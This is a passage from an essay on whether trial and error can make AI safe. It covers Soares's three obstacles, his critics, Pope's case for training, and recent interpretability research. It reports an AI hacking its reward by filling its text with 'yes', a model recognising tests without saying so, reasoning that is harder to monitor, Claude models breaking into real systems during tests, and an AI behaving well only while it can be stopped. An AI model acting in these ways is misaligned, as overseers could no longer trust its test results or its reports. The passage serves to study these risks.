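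OpenAI found the cause by counting words and comparing personalities, which took some understanding of the process but none of the mechanism. If it had understood the mechanism, it could have found the problem before release. Researchers could have examined what the Nerdy training changed inside the network and seen that creature words were becoming more likely, and whether this depended on the personality. They could also have checked whether the habit was still in the weights after OpenAI removed the reward. Instead, OpenAI depended on somebody thinking to count the right words, and it was lucky that the habit was harmless and easy to see.

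### When there is no second try

Yudkowsky's co-author Soares thinks that noticing problems and fixing them will eventually stop working. In 2023 he argued in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that AI used to be a science because its researchers were trying to develop a theory of how thinking works. They failed, and most of their successors no longer try. Soares takes Sutton's bitter lesson to suggest that the fastest way to build more powerful systems will probably continue to teach researchers little about how they work.

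Soares worries about what such systems will want. As the example of contraception showed, people don't simply want whatever natural selection favoured. He points to their complicated tastes in food, such as liking ice cream frozen but not melted. He expects a trained AI to care about similarly odd things that happened to coincide with reward in training.

He sees three obstacles to preventing this. The first is that the knowledge needed to direct an AI's goals would also help people make it more capable, probably sooner. If researchers could see the messy workings inside a network, they could remove whatever was hindering it long before they knew how to give it good goals.

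Second, officials can't tell a real solution from a fake one while the science is immature. Soares suggests that if researchers really understood these systems, they could write by hand small programs that do part of what trained networks do, and they could predict strange failures in advance. Several teams would have competing theories of how larger systems would behave. Without this understanding, he expects regulators to hear many confident claims and have no good way to choose among them.

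The third matters most for trial and error. Suppose you test whether Bob would make a safe dictator by letting him play dictator of your town for a month. He behaves well, but he knows the townspeople could stop him, so the test can't show what he would do with an army. Soares thinks the same will be true of an AI able to overpower everyone else. The first time it really has that option, its makers will be relying on an untested theory, and if the theory is wrong they won't get to try again.

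Soares adds that even an excellent theory can fail outside the conditions in which people tested it. Newton's formula for kinetic energy is accurate to better than one part in 100 million at the Earth's orbital speed. At 90 per cent of the speed of light, the true energy is more than three times what the formula gives. Before Einstein, the signs of a problem with Newton's physics were tiny, such as a drift in Mercury's orbit that differed from the prediction by about a hundredth of a degree per century.

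This is a good argument that trial and error can't make every use of an AI safe, but it doesn't show that people can't build such an AI by trial and error. Soares is worried because he thinks they can.

### Is building a way of finding out?

Several readers thought Soares had the history backwards. One said his opening sounded like claiming aerodynamics was a science until people started building planes. Another, crediting Shankar Sivarajan, found it strange to say that AI became less scientific when researchers finally had machine intelligence to study. This reader said that before then, a theory's standing depended mostly on its proposer's status. The same reader brought up the Wright brothers' gliders.

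The same reader gave an example from his own work, in which he was training a language model to write text that satisfied some principle. A second model judged each text by answering yes or no, and it was more likely to answer "yes" if the text contained that word. The first model's text became a little more agreeable, then had "yes" at the start of every sentence, and finally contained almost nothing else. Engineers normally prevent this by penalising a model for straying too far from the way it wrote before training. The penalty failed here because a language model assigns a fairly high probability to another "yes" after five in a row.

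One remedy was to stop training before the collapse, but the reader rated this the worst of four, because the model has already begun to learn the wrong thing by the time training stops. He preferred remedies that dealt with the cause, such as scoring the steps that lead to a good answer as well as the answer. He could rank the remedies only because he had worked out, by building the model, why it failed. This is decent evidence that engineers learn about mechanisms as they build. But he needed the failure first, and Soares thinks people can't risk a failure in the most dangerous cases.

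The readers also disagreed about how much to trust a system that nobody can take apart and check. Soares expects the inside of a network to be a mess of coincidences and hacks, like the human eye, whose wiring runs in front of the cells that detect light. His critic replied that eyes work well anyway, and that networks are sturdier than aeroplanes because later layers often correct the damage when researchers disable part of an earlier one. Someone else answered that the evidence that humans mostly care about one another comes from how they have used power over each other throughout history, and that AIs have no such record. On this view, the only ways to find out how a black box would use power are to give it power or to understand it thoroughly.

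People could also give an AI a little more responsibility at a time and stop if it did badly, as they do with junior doctors. This would be enough only if the last step resembled the earlier ones. Soares thinks it won't, and nobody can check before taking it.

### Pope's case for training

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who has criticised Yudkowsky's pessimism in detail, thinks people understand training better than this argument implies. He explains the ice cream differently. People learned to seek it out only because they ate some and their brains rewarded them for it. Evolution built those reward circuits long before anyone made ice cream, so it couldn't intervene, but developers can watch an AI throughout its training and decide what to reward. Pope therefore advises them not to reward AIs for bad actions.

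One critic asked whether this amounted to telling developers to use the correct reward. It largely does, and Pope admits that choosing the correct reward isn't easy, because developers often use a reward model without knowing exactly what it scores highly. The goblin habit fits his account well, since the model did more of what OpenAI had rewarded and OpenAI could trace the habit to a particular reward. But OpenAI hadn't known that it was rewarding goblins, so the account would have helped it explain the habit more than predict it.

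Pope also objects to treating training as an opponent that looks for ways to trick its designers, because gradient descent doesn't plan anything. His critic agrees that it doesn't, but points out that gradient descent searches for programs that score well, and one of those programs might plan.

Later in 2023 Pope and Nora Belrose argued that AIs should be easier to control than people. Developers can read and change every number in a network, and can run it in any situation as often as they like. Nobody can do this to a child, yet most children grow up to be reasonably decent. This access is an advantage, and every method of looking inside a network relies on it. But developers can read every number without knowing what the numbers mean, as AlphaZero's designers found.

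### How much can researchers see?

Interpretability research tries to find out how a trained network works. Researchers first looked for single units that stood for single ideas, such as "cat", and mostly didn't find them. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that in 2023 researchers found that combinations of units could stand for ideas, and trained other networks to map the combinations. The article reports that much of the excitement had gone within two years. Different teams produced different maps of the same model, and a combination that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text.

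The maps were still good enough for some impressive work. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The researchers trained a substitute network to imitate part of the model's calculations using 30 million "features". Many of these features corresponded to recognisable ideas. The researchers then traced which features activated which others as the model answered a question.

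Researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". It might have worked this out in two steps or memorised the connection between Dallas and Austin, and either method would earn the same score. A trace of the model's computation showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin", although a more direct shortcut also contributed. To check this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the model itself and activated those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

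They also asked the model for a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features and activated one for "green", they changed which word the model was likely to end on. A model trained to predict one token at a time had learned to plan ahead without anyone programming it to.

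Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They found planned words in about half the poems they examined, and couldn't tell whether the rest had none or their tools had missed them.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that produces descriptions in ordinary language. It uses two copies of a model. One turns a list of numbers from inside the model into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close, so the description has to carry information about the numbers. But it doesn't have to be true or even readable,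 and the researchers used other methods to check the descriptions.

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used these descriptions to find cases where the model believed it was being tested and didn't say so. These cases bear on Soares's story about Bob, because if a model can tell a test from real use, its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave later. Researchers may never learn from its answers alone that it can tell the difference.

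In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that early researchers had given up on single units too soon. One famous unit seemed to respond to both cats and cars, but he looked at the images again and decided that it detected V shapes. Another responded to "pr", some Bengali and scrambled-looking web code, and the Bengali and the code turned out to contain "pr" words too. Counting each unit's positive and negative activity separately, he estimated that about 90 per cent of what he examined in the open model Qwen3-32B had one main job. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that Goodfire could remove the weakest 92 per cent of unit activations in some models and raise the prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. However, testingthewaters wonders whether the methods would work on companies' private designs.

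Some people at OpenAI greeted this as a historic breakthrough, while many interpretability researchers were calmer. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) considers the result important but says it doesn't mean interpretability is about to be solved. He is right to separate the two, because a list of what every worker in a factory does wouldn't explain how the factory makes a car. Still, if Cammarata is right, the details inside a network are legible despite their vast number, and people might learn to read a network without ever having a general theory of intelligence.

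In Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Dean Ball writes that developers who understood a network could turn down the parts responsible for cheating, find out exactly why it did something strange, and watch for deception as it worked. At present, he says, they poke a model and see what happens, without really knowing why it worked.

The largest teams no longer aim for a full explanation. By December 2025, Google DeepMind's team had given up on reverse-engineering whole networks and turned to problems where it could measure progress, as Smith explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. His team had aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on research likely to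 help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Part of the reason is that developers are losing an easier way to monitor their models, which is to read the models' written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The other part is that Anthropic has incidents to explain. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty setup had connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for similar cases. Such records show what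 a model did, but investigators also want to know what it believed at the time, and Lindsey thinks interpretability can help them find out.

Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is working better. Some of the monitors on Anthropic's live systems already use such tools. But he says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard, so the company still has to rely mainly on others, including models' written reasoning, which he expects to become less informative.
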